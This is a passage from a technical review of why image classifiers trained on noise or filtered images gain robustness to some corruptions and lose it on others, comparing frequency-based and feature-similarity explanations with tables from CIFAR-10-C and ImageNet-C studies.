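Most of the energy in ordinary photographs lies in low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across the image. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give the usual approximation that a wave's amplitude is proportional to $1/f$, where $f$ is its frequency, so its power is proportional to about $1/f^2$. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue from theory and experiments that this imbalance is why convolutional networks respond unequally to different frequencies.

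Next, each corruption $C$ has a spectrum of its own. Yin and colleagues subtract the original image from the corrupted one, transform the difference and average the strength of each wave over many images:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)[i,j]|\,\big].$$

In CIFAR-10-C at severity 3, noise is spread over all frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

Gaussian noise adds the same energy at every frequency, but a photograph has much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so the noise swamps fine detail first. A network trained to classify noisy pictures should therefore do best by ignoring fine detail and relying on low frequencies. Adversarial training may work in a similar way. Yin and colleagues found that successful adversarial changes were spread across all frequencies, much like noise, when computed against a normally trained network, but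 lay mostly at low frequencies when computed against an adversarially trained one.

A network that relies on slow variation across an image should lose little accuracy when a corruption damages fine detail, but a lot when it disturbs the slow variation.

This argument only works if a network can recognise things from either slow or fast waves alone. Yin and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. With a severe low-pass filter, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. With a severe high-pass filter, accuracy reached 50% on pictures in which people can see almost nothing, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to print them. They also note that accuracy drops much faster as a filter removes slow waves than as it removes fast ones.

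Ordinary training does not favour the more robust kind of information. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. A network trained on such images can reduce its training error by relying on the pixel, but it then fails when the pixel is removed.

### Measuring how high-frequency a corruption is

To place corruptions on a scale, Yin and colleagues calculate the share of a corruption's energy that lies in high frequencies:

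$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

Here $H$ is the high-pass filter of width 27, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared values. The share is averaged over the test images and the five severities. Three corruptions are simple enough that we can work out their share by hand if we ignore the clipping of values to the range 0 to 1.

Independent noise on every pixel has the same expected energy in all 1,024 cells of the chart. The filter keeps 27 × 27 = 729 of those cells, so it keeps 729/1,024, or 0.71, of the noise's expected energy. The same fraction applies to any change whose energy is spread evenly across the cells.

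A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel. The difference $C(X)-X$ is then a flat image, which contains only the wave (0, 0). The filter deletes that wave, so the share is 0. (The benchmark's program raises the brightness of each pixel without adding equally to red, green and blue, so its actual share should be a little above 0.)

For the contrast corruption, with average $\mu$ and remaining contrast $k$, the difference is

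$$C(X)-X=\mu+k(X-\mu)-X=-(1-k)(X-\mu).$$

This is the photograph with its average subtracted, turned negative and scaled down. The factor $(1-k)$ cancels out of the share, so the result at every severity is the high-frequency share of the photograph without its average. If the photograph's power fell exactly as $1/f^2$, adding up the cells would give a share of about 0.27.

Fog has a similar effect. When the brightest value in the photograph is 1, the difference is $(1-k)(p-X)$, with the cloud pattern $p$ in place of the average. Both the cloud pattern and the photograph consist mainly of low frequencies, so high frequencies again make up a small share of the difference.

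Blur is less intuitive, because a blurred picture contains hardly any fine detail and yet Yin and colleagues count blur as high-frequency. Their measure looks at what the corruption changes, and what blur changes is the detail it removes. A simple blur, such as Gaussian blur, multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor $g$ that is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The spectrum of the difference is therefore

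$$\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)[i,j]=-(1-g[i,j])\;\mathcal{F}(X)[i,j],$$

which is almost zero for slow waves and equal to the missing detail for fast ones. Contrast fits the same formula with $g=k$ for every wave except the average. In other words, contrast weakens all the waves equally and blur weakens mainly the fast ones.

*Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2020) instead calls blur a low-frequency corruption, because it removes high-frequency information. With that label, the frequency explanation would predict that noise training makes networks worse on blur. But a network that relies on slow variation should cope well with blur, which leaves slow variation intact, so the definition based on $C(X)-X$ is the one that fits the argument. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*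 (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) uses the same share for ImageNet-C, with a circular filter, and also counts blur as high-frequency. *FastDINOv2* (2025) avoids the problem by listing only four low-frequency corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog and frost) and four high-frequency ones, all of them noise.

Whether a corruption counts as high-frequency or low-frequency is a matter of degree. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, score all nineteen CIFAR-10 corruptions with a different formula, which gives higher scores to corruptions with relatively more low-frequency content. Fog, contrast and brightness score between 12.0 and 12.9, and the four noises score between 3.6 and 3.8. Gaussian, defocus and glass blur are in between, at 7.0 to 7.8. Motion and zoom blur score 10.6 and 10.4, about the same as frost. This may help explain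 why, of the five blurs, motion blur lost the most accuracy when Yin and colleagues trained on noise.

### Testing one frequency at a time

A Fourier heat map is a chart of a network's error when every test image has a single wave added to it, with one cell for each frequency. Yin and colleagues take the wave $U_{i,j}$, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, and compute

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

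The number $v$ sets the strength, or norm, of the added wave. The sign $r$ is +1 or −1, chosen at random and separately for each colour channel. Cell $(i,j)$ of the chart shows the error rate on the altered images, and repeating the test for all waves completes the chart.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a norm of 4 and 1,000 random test images, and the ImageNet tests used a norm of 15.7 and the whole validation set. If the norm applies to each colour channel, as the formula suggests, a typical pixel changes by 4/32, or 0.125, on CIFAR-10 and by 15.7/224, or about 0.07, on ImageNet. On that reading, the wave added to CIFAR-10 images is slightly stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark.

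The normally trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies. At the very lowest frequencies, networks trained with either method did worse than the normal one, though Yin and colleagues call this difference subtle. On ImageNet, noise training had the same two effects.

Adding a single wave to images can greatly increase a classifier's error. Soklaski and colleagues ran similar tests on a normally trained Wide ResNet with a clean error of 5.7% on CIFAR-10. Waves with a norm of 1 raised its error to 24% on average and to 83% for the most harmful wave. With a norm of 4, the average was 68% and the maximum was 90%, which is no better than guessing.

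Reading a heat map as a picture of which frequencies a network uses is risky. Every cell has the same amount of added energy, but photographs have far more energy at low frequencies, which are near the centre of the chart. Relative to the photograph's own energy at the same frequency, the added wave is therefore small near the centre and large near the edges. Any network might look more robust at the centre for that reason alone. Comparing two networks at the same cell avoids this problem, and Yin and colleagues' argument relies mainly on such comparisons.

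Real corruptions contain many waves at once, so they also tested noise limited to a band of frequencies. They drew Gaussian noise for each colour channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, passed it through a low-pass or high-pass filter, and rescaled the result to a norm of 8 so that its total strength didn't depend on the width of the band.

With a low-frequency band of width 3, the noise contains only a constant offset and waves with at most one cycle in each direction, so it looks like uneven shading or a colour cast. On these images, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. With high-frequency noise, it did far worse than both.

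This is probably the clearest evidence for the explanation, because the tests differ only in the frequency of the noise. It also shows a large loss where the heat maps show only a subtle one, possibly because the noise was twice as strong.

### Filters in front of the network

Yin and colleagues also built the preference into networks directly, by training them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a low-pass or high-pass filter in front. The networks saw only filtered images in both training and testing. The low-pass filter had a width of 15 on CIFAR-10, which keeps 22% of the waves, and 45 on ImageNet, which keeps 4%. The high-pass filter had a width of 31 on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. The researchers applied the ImageNet corruptions in memory. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

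| | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Elastic transform | 86.0 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 56.4 | 62.1 | 52.6 |
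| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 28.3 |
| Pixelate | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 37.4 |

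On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter raises accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88% and on pixelate from 73% to 92%. It lowers accuracy on contrast from 82% to 69% and on fog from 90% to 82%. Clean accuracy falls by only 4 points, so a general decline doesn't fully explain the losses on fog and contrast. Noise training lowers accuracy on the same two corruptions, but this network was trained without noise. The average over all fifteen corruptions is 83%, the same as after noise training.

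The gains are distributed differently, though. Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by 25 points and on impulse noise by 29, compared with 7 and 6 for the low-pass filter. On ImageNet, the filter raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 49%, while noise training raised it to 70%. The filter leaves the network only the slow waves, and some of the noise lies in those waves. A preference for slow variation therefore accounts well for the gains on blur and the losses on fog and contrast, but probably for only a small part of the gain on noise. Most of that gain presumably comes from training on noise itself.

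JPEG compression also doesn't fit the frequency explanation. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on JPEG-compressed images from 66% to 57%, while noise training raised it to 70%. At the benchmark's quality settings, JPEG may disturb lower frequencies too, and the filter removes the fine detail that the network could otherwise use.

The high-pass filter should do the opposite. Yin and colleagues write that it lowers accuracy on clean images and on every corruption, but more so on the high-frequency ones. This holds for CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls by 2 points on fog and 4 on contrast, and by 14 to 18 points on shot noise, impulse noise, zoom blur and JPEG compression. The claim fails on ImageNet, where the filter raises accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%. Accuracy there falls by about 1 point on clean images, and it also falls on every other corruption.

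The ImageNet result supports the frequency explanation more strongly than Yin and colleagues' description of the result suggests, because it shows a trade-off in the opposite direction, with gains on low-frequency corruptions and losses on high-frequency ones. The filter is also surprisingly mild. By Yin and colleagues' definition, a width of 223 on a 224-pixel image deletes only the waves that are constant in either the horizontal or the vertical direction, which are less than 1% of the total. This removes the average of each row and column. It would take away some of the cloud added by the fog corruption and the flat grey of a faded picture, which may be why the filter helps. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding filter deletes 6% of the waves, so it discards more of the photograph along with the corruption.

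### Accuracy change against high-frequency share

Yin and colleagues plotted each corruption as a point, with its high-frequency share on the horizontal axis and the change in accuracy relative to the normally trained CIFAR-10 network on the vertical axis. They then fitted a straight line for each kind of training. The lines for noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter slope upwards, from losses on low-frequency corruptions to gains on high-frequency ones. For the high-pass filter, the loss in accuracy grows as the high-frequency share increases.

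These lines are weaker evidence than they look, because fifteen points are not many and several are near-duplicates, such as speckle and shot noise. The slope could also come from differences in how much room each corruption leaves for improvement. The normally trained network does worst on noise and glass blur, where accuracy can rise the most, and best on brightness and fog, where it can rise only a little but fall a lot.

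A table by Chan and colleagues can help separate the two explanations. It compares a normally trained ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on all nineteen corruptions. The rank correlation between a corruption's frequency score and its change in accuracy is about 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Using the normal network's accuracy instead of the frequency score gives about 0.83, so starting accuracy predicts the gains and losses almost as well.

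The adversarially trained network has nearly the same accuracy, between 69% and 78%, on seventeen of the nineteen corruptions, so the changes on those seventeen mostly reflect the normal network's accuracy. The exceptions are fog, at 56%, and contrast, at 41%. Contrast has the largest loss even though the normal network's accuracy on it, 75%, is only twelfth-highest of the nineteen. Room for improvement can't explain that, but frequency can.

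### Changing what a network relies on

Noise training and filters change the images, but Chan and colleagues changed which frequencies the network is sensitive to. They computed the Jacobian, a map of how much the network's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then took the map's Fourier transform and added a term to the training objective that pushed the map towards low frequencies or, with its sign reversed, towards high ones. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when they combined this with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training.

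| | Pushed towards fast waves | No push | Pushed towards slow waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| Impulse noise | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |

All four rows change in the direction that the frequency explanation predicts, for both pushes. However, the one-step adversarial training had failed without the push towards slow waves. Under a stronger attack, the network trained without that push got almost every image wrong, while the network trained with it got 46% right. The push may therefore have worked partly by making the adversarial training effective, which would produce the same kinds of gains and losses. Results also varied by several points between training runs.

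With ordinary training, the trade-off was much weaker. The push towards slow waves raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3%, while accuracy on contrast fell by less than 2 points and accuracy on fog rose slightly. A mild preference for slow waves may therefore do little harm, but Chan and colleagues found that a stronger push made overall performance worse.

Saikia and colleagues trained the network to produce smoother feature maps in its first layer. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records where a small filter's pattern appears in the image. During training, they took the absolute differences between each number and its neighbours to the right and below, summed them over the grid, and added a small multiple of the sum to the network's loss.

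They applied this penalty to a ResNet-18 that already used AugMix on ImageNet-100. Error fell on all the high-frequency corruptions and rose on low-frequency ones such as brightness, contrast and fog. Average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, while error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. The penalty worked best in the first layer and had less effect deeper in the network. Neither AugMix nor the penalty added noise to the training images, so the lower error on noise can't be due to training on it.

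Not every such method helps with noise. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained to respond the same way to an image and a low-pass copy of it. The network improved substantially on pixelate, but its accuracy on noise fell by 1.9%. The paper suggests that the method suppresses fine detail the network needs to tell some categories apart.

Another test uses networks that rely on slow waves without any special training. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue slides and fabrics. They found that ordinary networks based most of their decisions on a few slow waves, even though finer detail predicted the category better. They attribute this to background features such as shading. Guided by the spectra of Yin and colleagues,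 they chose fog as a low-frequency corruption and Gaussian blur as a high-frequency one. At the mildest severity, fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, while blur made little difference. When they removed the slowest waves from both the training and the test images, accuracy on foggy images improved by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used a wider range of frequencies, mild fog did little harm even before the slowest waves were removed.

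## What frequency does not explain

Yin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with slowly varying noise, and accuracy on fog fell sharply. It should have risen if noise training makes networks worse on fog by teaching them to rely on slow variation.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

To make the noise, they measured how much the fog corruption typically changes each wave in an image. They then added every wave $U_{i,j}$ at a random strength, drawn from a bell curve whose spread $\sigma_{i,j}$ matched fog's typical change at that frequency:

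$$\text{fog noise}=\sum_{i,j} n_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad n_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2).$$

Fog noise and fog therefore have the same average energy at every frequency. The table shows percent accuracy on the real fog corruption.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 90.0 |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 | 75.5 |

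Training on noise matched to the spectrum of fog lowers accuracy by 14.5 points on average, compared with 18 points for ordinary Gaussian noise, so the matching made the noise only slightly less harmful. The loss grows from 5 points at severity 1 to 28 points at severity 5, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain most of it.

The network's heat map shows that training made it more robust to low-frequency waves, but this robustness did not carry over to fog. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that frequency does not predict transfer in every case.

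### What a spectrum leaves out

The matched spectrum gives the average amount of energy at each frequency, but not how the waves line up with each other. For example, adding 1, 0, 0, 0 to a row of four pixels and adding 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 both have a strength of 1 at all four frequencies. But the first changes a single pixel, while the second changes all four by half as much.

The spectrum also doesn't show how a change depends on the image, which probably matters more for fog. Fog adds a cloud pattern and also fades the photograph, leaving 40% of its contrast at severity 5 on CIFAR-10.

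Fog noise adds blotches to a photograph without fading the subject, and the blotches are as likely to lighten an area as to darken it. A network trained on such images learns to find a clear subject among blotches, but it is not trained to recognise a faint one.

The contrast corruption shows the difference more clearly because it only fades the photograph. A program could undo most of the damage by stretching the pixel values back out, but it could not remove random noise with an identical spectrum without knowing which noise had been drawn. Yin and colleagues did not test whether fading causes the network's errors. One way to test this would be to train on fog noise and reduced contrast together.

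### Can a network ignore slow variation?

Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason. Photographs consist mostly of slow variation, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than slow variation. Their filtering experiments fit this explanation.

This asymmetry would explain why training on low-frequency noise is less effective than training on high-frequency noise. It does not fully explain the fog result, because the network became more robust to low-frequency waves but got worse on fog.

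The study of texture by Şirin and colleagues provides a test of the hypothesis because they deleted the slow waves. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform and arranges an image's waves in a grid with the slowest at the top left. Starting from that corner, they deleted one diagonal of the grid after another, converted the images back to pixels, and trained and tested a new network for each number of deleted diagonals.

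The gains on fog of up to 40% came from three collections of photographs:

- about 77,000 images of colorectal tissue in 14 categories
- about 350,000 images of fabrics in 27 categories
- about 30,000 images of the ground, such as leaves and grass, in 40 categories

The main results are for ResNet-50 and fog at severity 1. Şirin and colleagues found similar trends at severities 2 and 3. They also found them with three smaller networks, the convolutional MobileNet-V3 and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches.

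Deleting slow waves also improved accuracy on clean images. On the ground photographs, deleting only the first diagonal raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 69% to 76%, averaged over six training settings. That diagonal contains one number for each colour channel, the channel's average over the whole image. The network had apparently been using a photograph's overall brightness and colour as a shortcut. Deletion improved clean accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of the four networks and three collections. The exceptions were the two vision transformers on fabrics, where the pictures show people wearing the clothes and so contain a lot of misleading background.

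On CIFAR-10, by contrast, deleting slow waves improved clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and accuracy fell sharply once more than six diagonals were gone. Accuracy on mildly foggy images followed almost the same curve, so deletion brought no comparable gain on fog.

These results support only part of the hypothesis. Tissue and fabric images also have most of their energy at low frequencies, yet networks classified them better without the lowest ones. The important factor is therefore whether a network needs low frequencies to tell the categories apart, and the amount of energy there is a poor guide to that. Networks do need them for the objects in CIFAR-10, as Yin and colleagues supposed.

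However, none of the networks learned to ignore slow variation on their own, even where doing so would have made them more accurate, so the researchers had to remove it. This fits the idea that slow variation is hard for networks to ignore.

Even after deletion, the networks were much less accurate on foggy images than on clean ones, because they now depended on fine detail and fog disturbs some of that too. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

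### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer another explanation of transfer in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They argue that training on altered images improves robustness to a corruption when some of the altered images resemble the corrupted ones, regardless of how the altered images were made.

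None of the networks tested on CIFAR-10 had trained on motion blur, but those trained on overlaid geometric changes, such as shifts, handled it much better than a normally trained network. Networks trained on colour changes did not show this improvement. The geometric changes probably helped because several shifted copies of a picture, laid on top of each other, look like a blurred picture.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the features of a normally trained network, which are the numbers in its last layer before it chooses a category. Write $\hat f(x)$ for the features of image $x$. They represent an alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to the features:

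$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are similar if they change the features in a similar way, even if they do quite different things to the pixels.

An augmentation method usually produces many different alterations, so Mintun and colleagues look for the one that comes closest to the corruption. If $A$ is a large random sample of the method's alterations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption, the minimal sample distance is

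$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[f(c)\big]\Big\|.$$

They sampled 100,000 alterations for each method on CIFAR-10, and averaged over 100 images and 100 instances of the corruption.

### Why the closest example matters more than the average

It might seem more natural to compare the average alteration in training with the average corruption:

$$d_{\text{mean}}=\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[f(a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[f(c)\big]\Big\|.$$

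Mintun and colleagues show why this predicts error poorly. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. If a share $q$ of the training images has impulse noise, the distance between the averages is

$$d_{\text{mean}}=(1-q)\,\big\|f_{\text{blur}}-f_{\text{impulse}}\big\|,$$

where $f_{\text{blur}}$ and $f_{\text{impulse}}$ are the average changes to the features. When a tenth of the images have impulse noise, this distance has already reached 90% of its maximum. But the networks' error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. The minimal sample distance also stays low, because the training set still contains some images with impulse noise.

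Mintun and colleagues think this works because networks can memorise rare examples. A varied augmentation method may therefore protect against many corruptions, even if each one resembles only a few training images and the method's average is far from all of them.

Mintun and colleagues tested this with AugMix and found that having some training examples similar to the test corruptions mattered much more than having many of them. They drew 100,000 of AugMix's random alterations, ranked them by how close they came to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on small subsets. About 1,000 random alterations worked as well as the full method, which would normally produce 5 million. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations worked around 1% better than the full method, while performance was about 5% worse with only the most distant ones.

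### How well similarity predicts error

Mintun and colleagues ran a broader test using nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour. They trained a Wide ResNet on each of the 512 possible combinations and recorded its error on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and this error. The last column is the unweighted average for the group.

| Group | Correlation for each corruption | Average |
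|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Blur | motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, glass 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Weather | fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Digital | elastic 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelate 0.35, JPEG 0.33 | 0.53 |

The correlation is above 0.6 for all fifteen corruptions except brightness, pixelate and JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that the features may not represent it well. Error on brightness also differed little between the networks, so there was little variation to predict. Features from a different network, VGG-19, gave much the same pattern.

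Some of these correlations may depend largely on a single alteration. Solarize, one of the nine alterations, inserts bright pixels, as impulse noise does. Combinations that included solarize were much closer to impulse noise and had lower error on it. Even with 512 networks, the correlation of 0.90 may therefore mostly show only that solarize helps with impulse noise.

The measure also showed some similarities that people might miss. For example, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, was close to glass blur as well as to the noise corruptions. This makes sense because glass blur scrambles pixels, and it fits the large gains on glass blur after ordinary noise training.

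Fog was again a problem. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of common image edits, and its minimal sample distance did not predict its error on fog.

### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do less well on corruptions unlike its own. Mintun and colleagues built a test set of such corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns found online, then kept the ten whose average effect on the features was furthest from every corruption in ImageNet-C. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, noise made from a single wave, and distortion like that of light passing through water.

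Very destructive corruptions tend to be far from everything else, so choosing corruptions for distance alone might have produced a harder benchmark. To avoid this, Mintun and colleagues chose severities at which a normally trained network had about the same average error on both benchmarks. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

The table shows average error in percent. The gains are percentage-point reductions in error compared with normal training. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and the researchers applied both sets of corruptions in memory.

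| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.1 | 57.7 | n/a | n/a |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

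Every method's gain is smaller on the new benchmark than on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment keeps about two-thirds of its gain and AugMix 60%, but Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4 points better on the new benchmark. Results were similar on a matching version of CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix's gain fell from 15.9 to 11.1 points and Patch Gaussian's from 10.0 to 3.3.

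Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two were at most about 1 point worse, so the new benchmark is not simply harder for robust models.

The averages still depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Without the checkerboard and a noise called blue noise sample, the gains of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian almost disappear. Blue noise sample also shows a weakness in the measure, which placed it far from everything in ImageNet-C, even though Mintun and colleagues consider it similar in kind to impulse noise and every method improved performance on it. They suggest the measure may separate the two noises because impulse noise has bright pixels and blue noise sample has dark ones.

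Frequency may explain part of the shrinkage. Mintun and colleagues note that ImageNet-C-bar has fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C, and suggest this as a reason for SIN+IN's smaller gain. On brown noise, which is concentrated at low frequencies, Patch Gaussian raised error from 37.5% to 38.9%, and ANT raised it to 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised brown-noise error from 27.2% to 30.1%. These losses are small, but the frequency explanation predicts them because both methods train on noise. The new benchmark therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts.

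### The two accounts on the same cases

The next table compares predictions based on frequency and on similarity in three cases from experiments by Yin and colleagues. Low-pass filtering the training images stands in for training on blur, because both remove fine detail. The results are accuracy on the tested corruption before and after the change in training.

| Training | Test | Result | Frequency predicts | Similarity predicts |
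|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | 80% to 91% on CIFAR-10, 66% to 70% on ImageNet | a gain | a gain if some noisy images resemble compressed ones |
| Fog noise | fog | 90% to 75% on CIFAR-10 | a gain | little or no gain, if the two affect features differently |
| Low-pass filter | pixelate | 73% to 92% on CIFAR-10, 58% to 68% on ImageNet | a gain | a gain |

The frequency and similarity accounts can both explain the gain on JPEG compression, but neither does so convincingly. The low-pass filter's loss on JPEG compression on ImageNet counts against the frequency account. The similarity account would need a measurement of the distance between noise and compression. Its weak correlation for JPEG is discouraging, but the 512 networks provide little evidence about this case because none of the nine basic alterations adds noise.

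The frequency explanation is wrong about fog noise, and the similarity account may be right. Fog fades the subject and fog noise doesn't, so the two could easily affect a network's features differently. But neither team measured the distance between them, so this explanation is after the fact. The similarity account would predict an actual loss of accuracy on fog only if even the closest training image were further from fog than an unaltered photograph is.

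The pixelate result fits both accounts equally well. It is also an imperfect test of transfer from blur, because the filter stays in front of the network during testing and removes some of the sharp block edges that pixelate creates.

A fourth case supports the frequency explanation. Training on Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on the contrast corruption by 25 points on CIFAR-10, and the minimal sample distance can't account for a loss that large. The noise ranged down to almost nothing, so some training images were practically unaltered. The closest training image was therefore about as near to the contrast corruption as a normal network's training images are, and the measure would predict little change. The measure depends only on the most helpful example, so it can't reflect harm from the others.

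Similarity better predicts which corruptions a method will help with, while frequency better explains which ones it will harm. These explanations are compatible, and Mintun and colleagues say that frequency can affect error independently of similarity. Their similarity measure takes the network's features as given, so it can identify two corruptions as similar without explaining why. Shared frequencies could be part of the reason.

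### Frequency preferences across 48 models

Yin and colleagues compared a handful of networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, asked whether a network's preference for certain frequencies predicts its robustness across many kinds of training. They compared 48 ResNet-50 models trained only on ImageNet images, with methods that included augmentation, adversarial training and newer general training recipes.

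The study defined low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by clean accuracy, averaged over four filters that keep the lowest 10% to 40% of the spectrum. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filters. The study compared both biases with a robustness score that averages accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult.

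Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with this score and was related only to adversarial robustness. But the overall result combines two opposite trends. A stronger low-frequency bias went with lower robustness to corruptions among adversarially trained models, and with moderately higher robustness among the rest, which varied a lot.

Surprisingly, high-frequency bias correlated positively with robustness. Models that recognised some high-pass filtered images did better than those that recognised none, but beyond a certain point the benefit levelled off or reversed. Even the model with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of such images on average. Adversarially trained models had almost no high-frequency bias, so they may account for much of the correlation.

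Gavrikov and Keuper also tested models' preference for shape over texture and the range of frequencies at which noise most disrupts recognition. They concluded that none of these biases can explain generalisation on its own. Several correlations from earlier studies disappeared when they held the architecture fixed.

This is strong evidence against trying to make networks robust in general by giving them a low-frequency bias. It is weaker evidence against Yin and colleagues' explanation, which is about how gains and losses differ between corruptions. If a network gained 20 points on noise and lost 20 on fog, its average could stay the same and the explanation would still be correct. To test the explanation on these 48 models, researchers would have to correlate low-frequency bias with accuracy on each corruption separately.

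The study also found that accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar had an average correlation of 0.83 with the other benchmarks, excluding adversarial attacks and artistically restyled photographs. This is some reason for optimism about ImageNet-C-bar, since the average correlation for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was slightly lower, at 0.79.

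## Training against several groups at once

Training on noise alone makes networks more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others, so researchers have also tried varying the alterations widely, training on many corruptions together, and combining networks that specialise in different corruptions.

### Varied augmentation

AutoAugment edits training images with a mixture of operations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, because both are corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and the group figures are unweighted averages.

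| | Normal | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Noise | 64.1 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Blur | 75.1 | 80.4 | 86.4 |
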